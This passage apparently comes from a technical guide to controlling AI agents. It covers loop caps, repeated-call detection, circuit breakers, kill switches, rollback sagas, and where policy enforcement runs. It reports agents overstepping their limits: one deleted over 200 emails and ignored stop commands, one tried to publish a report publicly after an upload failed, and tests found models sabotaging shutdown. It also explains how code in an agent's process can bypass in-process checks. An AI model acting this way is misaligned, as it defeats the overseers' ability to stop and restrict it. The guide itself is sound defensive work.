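Only a limit shared by all the runs would end this loop. PolicyLayer's sample policy includes counters that reset at fixed intervals, with limits such as 30 tool calls per minute and two million tokens per day. The support agent could have a daily limit on emails to each customer and another on total spending. Every copy of the agent has to update the same counters, so they must be stored outside any single run. A shared limit also creates a new weakness, because a stranger who opens enough tickets can use up the day's budget and leave other customers without service.

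### Hou and colleagues' search for unbounded loops

Many developers leave out an effective limit even though their framework offers one. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in public code in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. In a feedback path, the result of one step leads back to an earlier step. State-growing actions add to stored data, such as a message history that gets longer on every pass. A loop that eventually stops still counts if the only things that could end it are outside the developer's control, such as the model's output or a tool's result.

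In the open-source project bisheng, for example, the code keeps calling a model for as long as the model requests tools, and adds to the message history each time. The code has a "break" statement, but it exits only an inner loop. A sample assistant from NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

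The researchers' analyser, IAL-Scan, reads Python source code without running it. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored state and limits. The description includes connections that exist only through a framework, such as a link between two LangGraph steps. It then builds a graph from the description and looks for cycles that the agent can enter and that contain an action that is costly or adds to stored state. For each cycle, it identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats, which might be a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result or an error.

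Finally, IAL-Scan tests whether a limit covers the cycle. A setting such as max_turns counts only if it constrains what controls the cycle or the whole scope in which the cycle runs; appearing nearby isn't enough. Suppose a writing agent may take five turns per draft, and an outer loop restarts it whenever a reviewing agent rejects the draft. The cap limits the turns spent on each draft but not the number of drafts, so IAL-Scan treats the outer loop as uncovered.

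A framework's default limit can stop a cycle only if it applies to the path the cycle takes. LangGraph's limit wouldn't stop a loop a developer wrote inside a single step, because the scheduler counts that step once however long it takes.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories and got 340 candidate cycles in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed the candidates and could only remove them, which left 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were cycles with effective limits that IAL-Scan did not recognise, such as a counter outside the loop body.

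Three patterns account for 47 of the 68 failures: uncapped retries (17), uncapped tool-call loops (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). LangGraph projects had 23 of the failures, projects using AutoGen (a Microsoft framework for conversations between agents) had 22, and CrewAI projects had four.

The search for candidates gave identical results every time, but the language model's review kept 68, 64 and then 60 of the confirmed failures over three runs. The published precision comes from the best of these runs. With the test for whether a limit covers the cycle switched off, the analyser raised 70 alerts, 60 of them confirmed failures. This is worse than the main result but identical to the third run of the complete analyser, so the experiment doesn't show that the coverage test improved the results. Checking whether a limit covers the cycle is still useful when reviewing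 an agent's code, as the example of the rejected drafts illustrates.

Dividing 47 by 6,549 gives 0.7%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that can loop without limit. IAL-Scan misses some cases. Hou and colleagues found seven of these by checking the alerts of two general-purpose AI methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285. The study also excludes loops that don't show up in source code, such as when an agent makes sensible-looking calls without getting any closer to its goal. The sample consists of public Python projects with at least one GitHub star, which may differ from the agents that companies run.

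The study doesn't measure how often agents fail to stop, either, because the researchers confirmed each failure by reading the code. A loop with no limit might end after two or three passes almost every time because the model stops requesting tools. The researchers established that at least 47 of these projects rely on the model to stop in this way.

### Detecting repeated calls

A cap of 15 turns still lets a stuck agent send a dozen copies of the same invoice. Repeated-call detection can stop it sooner. PolicyLayer and Narrative both list repeated calls to the same tool with the same arguments as a sign of a loop. To detect them, the toolkit turns each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and counts how often each fingerprint occurs:

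```python
call = json.dumps([tool_name, arguments], sort_keys=True)
key = hashlib.sha256(call.encode()).hexdigest()
seen[key] += 1
if seen[key] > 3:
    stop_run("same call made four times")
```

Sorting the keys gives the same hash to two calls that differ only in argument order. Counting identical calls over the whole run also catches an agent that alternates between two calls, which a comparison with only the previous call would miss. The threshold shouldn't be too low, because some repetition is normal. For example, an agent that repairs code has to run the same test command before and after its edit.

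Polling causes false alarms. Suppose the support agent has requested a refund and checks every minute whether the bank has processed it. Each check has the same arguments, and the first ten may all return "pending", so the detector would stop the agent even though it is behaving correctly. A developer could exempt the status tool and give it a time limit instead, or write a tool that waits and returns only when the status changes.

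The detector misses repeated calls whose arguments change slightly. If the agent opens one email with "Dear Ana" and the next with "Hello Ana", the hashes differ and Ana receives the same invoice twice. Hashing only the recipient and the invoice number would catch this, but it would also block a legitimate second email about that invoice. The developer therefore has to decide for each tool which arguments must match for two calls to count as the same.

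TanStack's AI toolkit uses the tool name and arguments to cache results instead. When the model repeats an identical call, the caching middleware returns the stored result without running the tool again. This saves money on repeated lookups, but it would be a bad choice for the refund check, because the agent would keep receiving the stored "pending" after the bank had paid.

### The $47,000 loop

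In the best-known story about a runaway agent, a market-research system reportedly cost $47,000 in 11 days in November 2025. In PolicyLayer's retelling, one of the system's four agents analysed material while another verified the analysis and asked for more, and the two kept going until someone shut them down. PolicyLayer blames the lack of a budget for each agent and of any mechanism that could end the session before the next call.

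The evidence for this is thin. PolicyLayer found several posts written as first-hand accounts, but they appear to share one original author. It found no named company and no conventional incident report. It still says the figure appears genuine, and marks the case as partly verified. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The account gives weekly spending of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 before the final $47,000, but 11 days is less than two weeks. The earlier weeks might describe the system before the loop began, though the account presents all the figures as one episode.

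The mechanism is plausible whether or not the incident happened as described, and it's one of the patterns Hou and colleagues found in real code. Spending $47,000 in 264 hours averages about $178 an hour. At that rate, a shared budget of $500 would have ended the run in under three hours. Repeated-call detection might not have ended it, because the agents presumably wrote something new in every round.

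## Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker responds to failures, whereas a 15-turn cap ends a run whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the mail system stops working, the breaker blocks further emails after a few errors and later tests whether the system has recovered. Engineers usually credit the pattern to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007), though Marc Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer, notes in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that its origin is unclear.

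### Closed, open and half-open

A circuit breaker wraps calls to something that may fail. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes its three states. Their names come from electrical circuits, where a closed circuit carries current.

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens.
- **Open:** the breaker returns an error immediately, without making the call. After a set time, it becomes half-open.
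- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few test calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If one fails, it opens again.

In outline, a breaker for the mail system looks like this:

```python
def call(tool, arguments):
    if state == "open":
        if now() - opened_at < 60:
            return error("mail system unavailable")
        state = "half-open"
    try:
        result = tool(arguments)
    except ToolError:
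        failures += 1
        if state == "half-open" or failures >= 5:
            state, opened_at = "open", now()
        raise
    state, failures = "closed", 0
    return result
```

This version counts consecutive failures and assumes one call at a time. Real libraries often count failures over a sliding window of recent calls, and some also trip on slow responses. An open breaker saves the caller from waiting for a call that will probably fail, and it gives the failing system a chance to recover.

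### When a model makes the calls

A breaker for an agent can also trip on denied actions, fast spending or unusual behaviour. *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit, describes a detector that looks for sudden bursts of calls, use of tools outside the agent's permitted list, and abnormal entropy in the agent's actions, meaning that they vary unusually little or unusually widely. Low entropy suggests a loop, and high entropy suggests that someone has compromised the agent.

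Such thresholds need tuning for each agent. The tutorial's sample settings flag entropy above 3.5, but the support agent has only four tools, so its entropy can never exceed 2 (log₂ 4) if the detector measures entropy in bits and groups actions by tool. At the other extreme, the tutorial rates an agent that has made 20 identical searches in a row as low risk.

Agents also differ from ordinary software in how they respond to an open breaker. A programmer decides in advance how ordinary software will respond, such as by hiding a feature or asking the user to try later, but an agent's model reads the error and chooses what to do next. If it can't email Ana her invoice, it might post the invoice in a Slack channel. In the incident at Anthropic, an agent responded to a failed upload by trying to publish the report on a public site. So the policy checks still have to cover every other route, and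 the error message should give the model a safe next step, such as leaving the ticket for an employee.

Microsoft's general guide to the pattern mentions that an open breaker can return a meaningful default value instead of an error. This is risky for an agent. If the breaker on read_database returned an empty list, the model could tell Ana that she had no account.

### How three layers of retries make 64 calls

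Suppose the mail library tries to send each message up to four times. The function behind send_email calls the library up to four times, and the model calls send_email up to four times. If the mail system is down, one request to email Ana becomes:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls

Each layer's setting looks reasonable on its own, and the developers who chose them may not have coordinated. A fourth layer with the same setting would raise the total to 256 calls. Overload is a common reason for calls to fail, so the extra calls often add load to a system that is already overloaded.

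A breaker between the library and the mail system, set to trip after five failures, would let five of the 64 calls through. The other 59 would fail immediately inside the company's own software. But the model would still receive up to four errors, and the company would pay for a response to each, so it's better to also limit retries to one layer.

### Separate and shared breakers

Suppose the company runs 100 copies of the support agent, each with its own breaker that opens after five failures. If the mail system goes down, the copies can make 500 failing calls before every breaker is open. A single shared breaker would block new calls from all the copies after the fifth failure. If each copy makes one call at a time, at most 99 other calls are still in flight when the shared breaker opens, so at most 104 calls can fail.

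Separate breakers can do even worse if their counts, like the per-run caps, restart with each ticket. If every run stops after three failed emails, no breaker reaches the five failures needed to trip it, and a day with 10,000 tickets can produce 30,000 failed calls.

Circuit breakers can also open too early. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. Each client had its own breaker, which blocked only retries. The breakers began to open at about half the intended failure rate, because each client judged the service from a small sample of calls. Splitting the same traffic among 1,000 clients made this worse.

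Sharing a breaker between clients solves the problem of small samples, but it adds complexity because the clients have to exchange information. It also lets one faulty agent affect the others. If one copy of the agent submits five malformed addresses and the breaker counts each rejection, the breaker trips and no copy can send email. A shared breaker should therefore count timeouts and overload errors, not rejections caused by bad requests. Slack's engineers put breakers in the service that coordinates their software builds and tests, where the breakers could postpone requests as well as drop them.

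### Breakers and error budgets in Microsoft's toolkit

The reliability module of the Agent Governance Toolkit borrows from site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of running services to measured targets. Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), gives each agent one breaker, which opens when the failure count reaches five. Each success subtracts one from the count. If calls alternately fail and succeed, the count keeps returning to zero and the breaker never opens. If calls repeatedly fail twice and then succeed once, it opens on the eleventh call.

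The specification reserves the half-open state for a future version, so someone has to reset an open breaker by hand. The tutorial's breaker instead tests for recovery after 30 seconds. Developers need to know which kind is running, because if the breaker needs a manual reset, a brief outage at night could leave the agent blocked until morning.

An error budget is the amount of failure a company accepts over a period. If the target is 99.5% success, the agent may fail at five tasks in every 1,000. When the agent has used up the budget, the toolkit can send an alert, freeze new deployments, slow the agent down or open its breaker. By default, it only sends an alert, which doesn't stop the agent. In the retelling of the $47,000 loop by tianpan.co (2026), the team's billing alerts worked as designed, but the loop still cost $47,000. A Microsoft post from April describes a stronger response: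 the system restricts an agent's capabilities when more than 1% of its actions violate policy.

The specification wrongly compares the number of failures with a budget expressed as a fraction. In its worked example, the budget is 0.005 and one of ten tasks fails. That failure counts as 1.0, which exceeds the budget. One failure in 1,000 tasks would also exhaust the budget, though it should use only a fifth of it. If the software follows this formula and the developer has set the breaker to open when the budget runs out, the first failed task will block the agent.

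The burn rate, which should show how quickly the agent is using its budget, has a similar problem. The formula divides the budget by the number of seconds in 30 days but doesn't divide the failure rate by time. One failure in 100,000 tasks gives a burn rate of about 5,200, and the critical alert fires at 10, so staff would soon learn to ignore the alert.

The tutorial's sample code contains another mistake. When an agent overspends badly enough to trigger a "kill" alert, the code records one failure, with a comment that this trips the breaker. But the breaker needs five failures to trip, so it normally stays closed.

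Google's *AI in SRE* describes a different use of error budgets, as one input to a risk assessment made before an AI agent changes one of Google's production systems. The assessment also considers active incidents and ongoing deployments. An action that is usually acceptable may be too risky when the service has already had several failures.

### Failures that spread between agents

OWASP, a software security organisation, defines a cascading failure as a single fault that "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm" (quoted in Fainstein, *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*). The fault can be a false statement as well as a broken tool. For example, a billing agent might misread Ana's record and report that the company owes her $900. A reply agent then promises her the money, and a payments agent sends it. Every call succeeds, so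 none of the three breakers counts a failure.

Microsoft's threat model lists cascade detection as one of the reliability module's functions. However, the incident detector in the specification groups warning signals only if they come from the same source within five minutes. A single fault that caused trouble in three agents would therefore produce three separate incidents.

The detector also treats a spike in tool failures as too minor to create an incident. If the mail system goes down and each of the 100 agents gives up after two failed emails, no breaker opens and the spikes create no incident. A mail system counter shared by all the agents would have reached 200 failures.

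### Brooker's objection

Brooker argues that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a total one. In his example, a database stores names on three machines: A–H, I–R and S–Z. A convention for people called Aaron comes to town, and the sign-ups overload the first machine, but requests for Jane and Tracy still work. A breaker on the whole database would block those requests too if it opened, and would do nothing about the overload if it stayed closed. Large systems are designed to keep serving some customers when one part fails, and the breaker defeats that design.

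The support agent has the same problem if one email provider starts rejecting its messages. A breaker on send_email would then cut off every customer, including those with other providers. Microsoft's breaker isolates the whole agent, which could then no longer read the database or even tell staff on Slack that something was wrong. An attacker could trigger this by deliberately causing a few failures.

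The usual solution is to give each breaker a narrower scope. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss an outage at Audible, the audiobook company, which began when the data describing one popular book went missing. The app, and then its listeners, retried the failed requests until the servers ran out of capacity. A breaker for that book would have helped, but one for all audiobook requests would itself have caused an outage.

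The company could similarly have one breaker for each email provider. But narrow breakers take longer to collect enough failures to trip. With a breaker for each customer, a total outage would look like thousands of small ones. The caller also has to know how the other system is divided, and Brooker thinks callers mostly shouldn't know this. The receiving system can report which part is overloaded, but then both sides need extra software.

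Another option is to block only retries and let every first attempt through. Jane and Tracy would keep their service, and the overloaded machine would get no extra traffic. Brooker prefers a variant called a token bucket. Each retry uses one token, and each successful call adds a fraction of one, such as a tenth. When failures are rare, there are enough tokens for nearly every retry. When most calls fail, the tokens run out and few retries go through.

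Both methods need to distinguish a retry from a first attempt. A mail library can do this easily because it makes its own retries. But when a model repeats a call, the tool receives it as a new request, perhaps with slightly different wording. The toolkit would have to recognise the repetition, as the repeated-call detectors try to do.

### Harm that a breaker doesn't count

If the agent sends Ben's invoice to Ana, the mail system reports success, and under Microsoft's rule the failure count drops by one. A breaker that counts errors measures whether the tools are working, so it can miss an agent that misuses them.

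A breaker that counts policy violations works better, but it still trips only when violations reach a threshold. If it detects violations only after the actions have run, a threshold of five allows five harmful actions. A percentage threshold can allow many more. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, 1% is 100 violations. One catastrophic deletion among 1,000 harmless calls is only about 0.1%, which would not trip a 1% threshold. Actions that must never happen therefore need a check before the call.

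Loops can also escape a circuit breaker, because every call in a loop like the one between the writing and reviewing agents returns normally. One answer is to measure progress. *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop* describes middleware that ends a run after 15 tool calls without progress in the task's state, and tianpan.co recommends a similar limit. If any change to the report counted as progress, each new draft would reset the count. The number of open reviewer comments might be a better measure, though agents that keep raising and resolving new comments could satisfy that too.

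### A stop command is not a kill switch

A kill switch ends a run immediately when a person or a rule triggers it, and doesn't test for recovery. Prakash, in *Why Your AI Agent Needs a Kill Switch That Actually Works*, describes an AI alignment director at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw work on her inbox. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it deleted more than 200 emails and continued after she typed commands to stop, so she ran to her computer and killed the processes. Prakash connects the failure to the agent's software, which had compressed older messages to save space. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) uses the incident to warn lawyers that a confirmation step may fail.

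Her approval rule and her stop commands were both text for the model to interpret. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's response. A stop button in an agent's interface should likewise end the loop in software instead of adding "stop" to the conversation.

Microsoft's kill switch can fail to stop an agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, the switch works by running a callback, a function that the developer has registered to stop the agent. If the callback is missing, crashes or takes longer than five seconds, the toolkit records the kill but marks the agent as not terminated. It still removes the agent from the kill switch's register, so a second attempt may have no callback to run. The first example in Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* registers no callback, yet the tutorial describes the agent as terminated. An operator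 should check the "terminated" field, and preferably also check that the process has gone. The toolkit's quarantine feature is weaker still, because the reference implementation records that an agent is in quarantine but doesn't restrict it.

Even a working switch takes time. Microsoft's default rate limit for a standard agent allows a burst of 40 requests and then 20 per second. In the five seconds that the switch may wait for the callback, the agent could make:

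40 + 5 × 20 = 140 requests

For an untrusted agent, with a burst limit of 10 and a rate limit of five per second, the figure is 35. Tighter rate limits therefore make a slow kill switch less dangerous.

### Calls in flight and half-finished work

Stopping the agent doesn't cancel a request it has already sent. If the support agent is stopped while waiting for the mail system to respond, Ana may or may not get her invoice, and the agent's log won't show which. Somebody has to check the mail system before sending the invoice again.

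A common remedy for half-done work is the saga, a sequence in which each step has a compensating action that reverses its effect. In Microsoft's *Saga Orchestration*, an agent proposes a code change, runs the tests and deploys the result. If the deployment fails, the toolkit undoes the earlier steps in reverse order, cancelling the tests and then closing the proposal. The preview version of the kill switch compensates steps still in progress because it can't yet hand them to another agent.

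Some actions can't be undone. Microsoft's April post gives the sequence "draft email → send → update CRM", where the CRM is the company's customer database. If the update fails, the toolkit can't unsend the email, so it marks that step as a failed compensation and refers the whole saga to a person. *Saga Orchestration* advises putting irreversible steps last, which the April example doesn't do. Updating the database first would be safer, because the toolkit can reverse the update if the email fails. This works for only one irreversible step, because if there are two, the second can fail after the first has run.

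A timeout can leave a completed step in place after a rollback, because the toolkit compensates only the steps it has recorded as successful. Suppose the agent requests a refund and the bank pays it, but the bank's reply arrives after the timeout. The toolkit records the refund as failed, reverses the earlier steps and marks the saga as completed, but Ana still has the money. The application should check with the bank whether the refund went through before treating the timeout as a failure.

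Compensating actions also need working software. An agent that has stopped running can't reverse its own steps, and a compromised agent shouldn't try. If the reversal includes an apology email and the mail breaker is open, the email has to wait in a queue. It is often easier to make the original action reversible. For instance, delete_file could move attachments to a folder that another system empties after 30 days.

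### Who may restart the agent

Automatic recovery suits a breaker that opened because of an outage. The test call should be harmless, such as requesting the mail system's status rather than sending the next customer's invoice. Microsoft's pattern guide suggests starting with an open period of a few seconds and lengthening it to minutes if the fault persists.

Automatic resetting doesn't suit a breaker that opened because the agent kept attempting forbidden actions. If that breaker allowed one test call a minute, an attacker would get 1,440 more attempts a day. A person should find the cause before resetting the breaker, and the reset should require a permission that the agent doesn't have. As Zof AI's *Kill Switches and Circuit Breakers* puts it, an agent that can grant itself permission to continue "has no meaningful stop". The company, which sells software for reliability agents, also recommends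 that an agent stand down if the control system doesn't answer in time, so that cutting the connection to the controls stops the agent.

### What the switch has to reach

By the time someone presses the switch, the agent may have started sub-agents, handed out access keys and opened parallel threads. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that stopping the parent agent does not stop its sub-agents. It also cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms, another reason not to rely on the model's cooperation. Kelly, on the blog of the agent-control company Waxell, adds that a kill switch must also mark the session as stopped, suppress the message announcing that the job is finished, and find the sub-agents' own sessions. These steps involve different systems, so each can fail separately.

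For the support agent, an effective switch would have to do all of the following:

- end the loop and any scripts or sub-agents it has started;
- cancel queued emails and scheduled jobs, such as the nightly summary;
- prevent new tickets from starting new runs;
- turn off any supervisor program that restarts the agent after a crash;
- revoke the agent's credentials for the mail system, Slack and the database.

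The last step, revoking credentials, also stops processes that the company has lost track of, provided they use the same credentials and the other systems apply the change immediately. It only works quickly if the agent has its own credentials. If the support agent shares a mail account with the billing department, revoking access stops the invoices too, so an employee may hesitate for the few minutes that matter. The company can find such problems by starting a test run with a sub-agent and a queued email, pressing the kill switch, and checking the mail system's log to confirm that nothing more goes out.

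## Where the check runs: inside the agent's process, in a gateway, or in the operating system

Microsoft's kill switch runs in the same process as the agent it is meant to stop, and Microsoft's policy engine does too by default. A process is a running program with its own memory, and code in a process can usually read and change anything in that memory. A company that wants more separation can move the check to a gateway or have the operating system confine the agent.

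Suppose the rule is that the support agent may email only the customer on the ticket. Where the company enforces this rule affects whether the check passes two of Anderson's tests: that every action has to go through it, and that the agent's code can't alter it. A check that runs further from the agent also usually has less information about what the agent is doing.

### A library beside the agent

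A policy library inside the agent's process can apply the email rule exactly, because a wrapped send_email function receives the recipient and the body as named values and the same program can look up the ticket. But it checks only the calls that developers route through it, so it would miss the nightly summary, which uses the mail library directly.

Microsoft's *Agent OS*, the package page for its policy engine, describes the product as Python middleware that runs in the same process as the agents, and advises, "For true isolation, run agents in containers." In the toolkit's main README, Microsoft says that every Python agent framework has the same trust boundary and recommends a separate container for each agent.

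The product's vocabulary can obscure where the check runs. Microsoft's package is called agent-os-kernel, and a diagram on its page divides "user space" from "kernel space". On an ordinary computer, the processor stops a user's program from writing to the kernel's memory. In Microsoft's package, both "spaces" are parts of one Python program. The toolkit also has "execution rings", named after a processor's privilege levels, but the README describes them as logical tiers that the processor doesn't enforce. Xu and colleagues also call the governing part of their design a kernel, but they specify a runtime that is formally separate from whatever it governs. A buyer therefore has to ask which process the "kernel" runs in.

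The toolkit's one defence against tampering is to compare its own modules with stored hashes at startup. This detects changes to the files, but not changes made in memory after startup.

### Structured calls and running code

How much the shared process matters depends on what the agent can run. The support agent has only the four narrow tools, so nothing its model writes is run as code. An attacker who fully controls the model can propose any call, but can't change the library unless a tool can reach its files. An in-process check can work well for an agent like this.

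A tool that runs code may give the model a way around the check. Some toolkits execute the model's Python inside their own process, where it has the same privileges as the check and may be able to avoid it or change its result. If the toolkit starts each script as a separate process, the script doesn't share the library's memory. But it often runs under the same user account, so it may be able to edit the policy files or contact the mail system without calling send_email.

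Plug-ins from other companies also run in the agent's process, alongside any code the model writes. A malicious plug-in can do harm without manipulating the model.

Running the library and the agent in one container, following Microsoft's advice to use containers, limits what both can reach but doesn't protect the library from the agent. Hostile code in the support agent's process couldn't read the billing department's files elsewhere on the machine, but it could still defeat the email rule. To protect the rule, the company has to move it out of the agent's process.

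### A gateway has to be the only route

A sidecar is a small gateway that runs in its own container next to the agent's. In Microsoft's design for Kubernetes, a system for running containers, the agent contacts the sidecar over a local network connection. The sidecar reads the agent's tool calls, so it can apply the email rule nearly as well as a library can. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts it with the sidecars in a service mesh, which encrypt and route traffic between services without interpreting it.

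The sidecar is also harder to alter because code in the agent's container can't write to the sidecar's memory. A hostile script there can't change or remove the rule unless it can edit the sidecar's policy files or use the sidecar's administrative functions.

However, the sidecar can only block calls that are sent to it. The same FAQ says it intercepts tool calls, but lists as a current limitation that the agent must send it each call explicitly. Microsoft plans to redirect the calls automatically with iptables or eBPF, which are Linux kernel features. The sidecar would then rely on the operating system to make its check unavoidable.

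Network rules alone don't solve this. Microsoft's *Integrating with NVIDIA OpenShell* includes sample rules that let the agent contact only the sidecar and OpenAI's servers. Under these rules, a script that skipped the check could not send email, because it couldn't reach the mail system. But the agent couldn't send email either, even with permission, because the sidecar only returns a verdict and the agent makes the call itself. To let the agent send approved email, the company would have to add the mail system to the permitted destinations, and then the script could reach it too.

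A gateway that forwards calls avoids this problem. The agent sends its email request to the gateway, which checks it and passes it on to the mail system. The network rules allow only the gateway to reach the mail system, so the agent can't contact it directly. The gateway and the agent should preferably run in separate Kubernetes pods (groups of containers that run together). Containers in a pod share one network address, so an ordinary Kubernetes network rule can't allow traffic from one and block it from another.

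A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. Google's semantic governance gateway checks the model's responses, so it would miss the nightly summary, which doesn't begin with a tool call from the model. A gateway in front of the mail system would catch it.

A forwarding gateway still needs a trustworthy source for the facts it uses in its checks. To apply the email rule, it needs the address of the customer on the ticket. If it accepts an address from the agent's process, hostile code there can supply a false one. The gateway can look up the address in the database instead, but it needs a ticket number, and the agent could give the number of someone else's ticket. The system that starts each run would have to supply the ticket number to the gateway.

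Moving the policy engine to a sidecar does not move all of Microsoft's other controls with it. In the FAQ's diagram of a pod, the execution rings and the kill switch are still inside the agent's process, so whoever deploys the agent also needs a way to stop the whole container from outside.

### What a sandbox can enforce

A program can open a file or make a network connection only through the operating system's kernel, which can block the request. The kernel's restrictions also apply to any scripts and sub-agents that the program starts. If the nightly summary runs in the sandbox, it is subject to the same network rules as the agent. The agent's code can't change those rules unless it has too many privileges or the kernel has a flaw.

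Containers share the host machine's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel and a hypervisor separates it from the host. Microsoft's *Agent Sandbox*, part of the same toolkit, offers five backends, including hardened containers, a managed Azure service and tiny virtual machines that can isolate a single call. Docker also uses small virtual machines for its sandboxes. An administrator lists the domains and addresses that agents may contact, and chooses which folders they can see and whether they can write to them.

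Folder rules can fix one of the support agent's earlier weaknesses, that delete_file might reach the policy folder. If the company makes the attachments folder writable and the policy folder read-only, neither delete_file nor a script can change the policies on disk. Code inside the library's own process could still change the copy in memory.

A sandbox has much less information about the purpose of an action than a library does. For email, it mainly controls whether a program may connect to the mail server, and it has to let the support agent connect. An invoice for Ana and a customer list for a stranger both travel over an encrypted connection to the same server. A proxy at the edge of the sandbox could decrypt the traffic and read the recipient, but it would have to parse the mail system's requests, which is the same work any other gateway does.

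### OpenShell

OpenShell, an open-source runtime from NVIDIA still in early preview, combines these pieces. Each agent gets its own sandbox, and a gateway turns the operator's policy into decisions about what the agent can read, write, run or contact. The three main components, the sandbox, a policy engine and a privacy router, all run outside the agent's process. The policy engine uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a process can reach. In *The Container Was Always There*, suthakamal describes installing OpenShell on a busy server and starting a first sandbox within five minutes.

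According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's gateway also adds the real API keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. This addresses a gap that Microsoft acknowledges in its own toolkit, which doesn't track the credentials an agent has collected. An email token received for one task remains available during the next, when the agent may have no reason to send email. With OpenShell, hostile code would find no real key to steal, but it could still make any request that the gateway would complete with the key.

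Microsoft recommends using its toolkit and OpenShell together as complementary layers. In its example, an agent tries to open an issue (a problem report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The toolkit checks the agent's identity and trust score, applies its policy, and confirms that a parent agent has delegated permission to create issues. OpenShell then checks that the network rules allow POST requests, which submit data, to GitHub's programming interface, and that the agent may run curl, a program for making web requests. Either layer can block the action.

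OpenShell's rule, as given, is much broader than the toolkit's. It would also let the agent post comments or create repositories, because those actions use POST requests to the same address. Only the toolkit restricts the agent to creating issues. One of the two set-ups in Microsoft's guide installs the toolkit as a library inside the sandbox. There, only OpenShell's rule would limit hostile code that got past the library.

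Microsoft's other example is a request to a cloud machine's metadata address, where programs can obtain the machine's credentials. The toolkit denies the request before it reaches OpenShell. This rule belongs in the sandbox, because applying it requires no knowledge of the agent's task, and the sandbox would also stop a script that had bypassed the toolkit. The guide's sample network rules would block the request, since they allow only listed destinations.

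OpenShell isolates each sandbox separately. Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* lists three subjects that NVIDIA's documentation leaves out: communication between agents, agents' identities, and communication across sandboxes. Tigera sells networking software for Kubernetes, so it has a commercial interest in that gap, but the gap matters if a company splits its support agent into a billing agent and a reply agent. Each agent could obey its own sandbox's rules while customer data passed from one to the other and out by email.

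### Governed MCP

Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that a safety library "cannot be the privilege boundary" between an agent and its host. The library has only the privileges of the process it runs in, so other code in that process can undo any protection added inside the library, including more validation or signatures.

This is right for a process that runs untrusted code. It goes too far for an agent like the support agent, because Son treats the agent's program as the attacker. The support agent runs the company's own code, and an attacker who controls only the model's text doesn't control that code.

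Son's alternative is a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run as WebAssembly, a form of code that can affect the outside world only through functions its host provides. Those functions lead into the kernel, where a tool call goes through six layers:

1. The gateway compares the call with the tool's declared format.
2. It checks whether agents of this trust level may use the tool.
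3. It applies a rate limit.
4. It searches the arguments for known signs of prompt injection.
5. A language model judges whether the action is dangerous.
6. The gateway applies 12 fixed rules.

An ordinary kernel receives only a program's requests for files and connections. Anima OS handles tool calls, so its gateway receives the tool's name and arguments. The gateway therefore has most of the information that a library inside the agent's process would have but, like a kernel, it is outside the agent's reach.

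The gateway reads the probabilities that the model in the fifth layer assigns to two possible answers, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous", rather than having it write an answer. It converts these into a confidence score and denies the call if "Dangerous" scores above 90%. Between 70% and 90%, it logs a warning but lets the call continue to the fixed rules. If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every call.

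Son's system is designed around a single gateway. To test whether every action goes through it, Son listed the routes from agents to the system. Of 59 routes, 43 were governed and 10 needed no check because they only read metadata or touched no protected resource. The list showed that the other six could reach protected resources without a check. All six are system calls for ordinary programs, outside the WebAssembly interface, and Son plans to close them. The first version of the paper claimed complete coverage of 123 routes, and the July revision withdraws that claim.

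The accuracy test used 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled. The gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only 10 dangerous calls. The published scores imply that it still raised nine false alarms, which suggests that these came mostly from the fixed layers. Removing only the search for injection patterns improved the results slightly, to 31 dangerous calls caught.

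Son's experiment compares a kernel gateway that has a model judge with one that doesn't. The drop from 30 to 10 without the judge shows that it helps on these calls. It doesn't establish Son's conclusion that semantic checks belong in the kernel, because the same judge in a sidecar would presumably have caught the same 30. The reason to put the judge in the kernel is that agents can't avoid or alter it there, and the evidence for that is the list of routes and the design itself.

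The kernel also doesn't improve the judge's decisions. One call it allowed would have hidden every file in a website's folder by renaming them all, which the model treated as routine housekeeping. The gateway doesn't yet scan tool results or connect to outside tool servers over the web.

Son accepts that the design relies on the software that confines WebAssembly programs, which has had serious bugs. For a company facing a skilled attacker who knows about such bugs, Son recommends a hypervisor, with the gateway's checks running inside the virtual machine.

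### What separation costs

Moving a fixed rule into the kernel adds very little delay. The five layers of Son's gateway that don't use a model and its log together take 11.3 microseconds per call. Microsoft reports a median of 12 microseconds to evaluate a one-rule policy in the README for its in-process toolkit, though the two tests checked different things. Virtual machines can also start quickly, and Microsoft gives a start-up time of under a millisecond for the smallest kind in its sandbox package.

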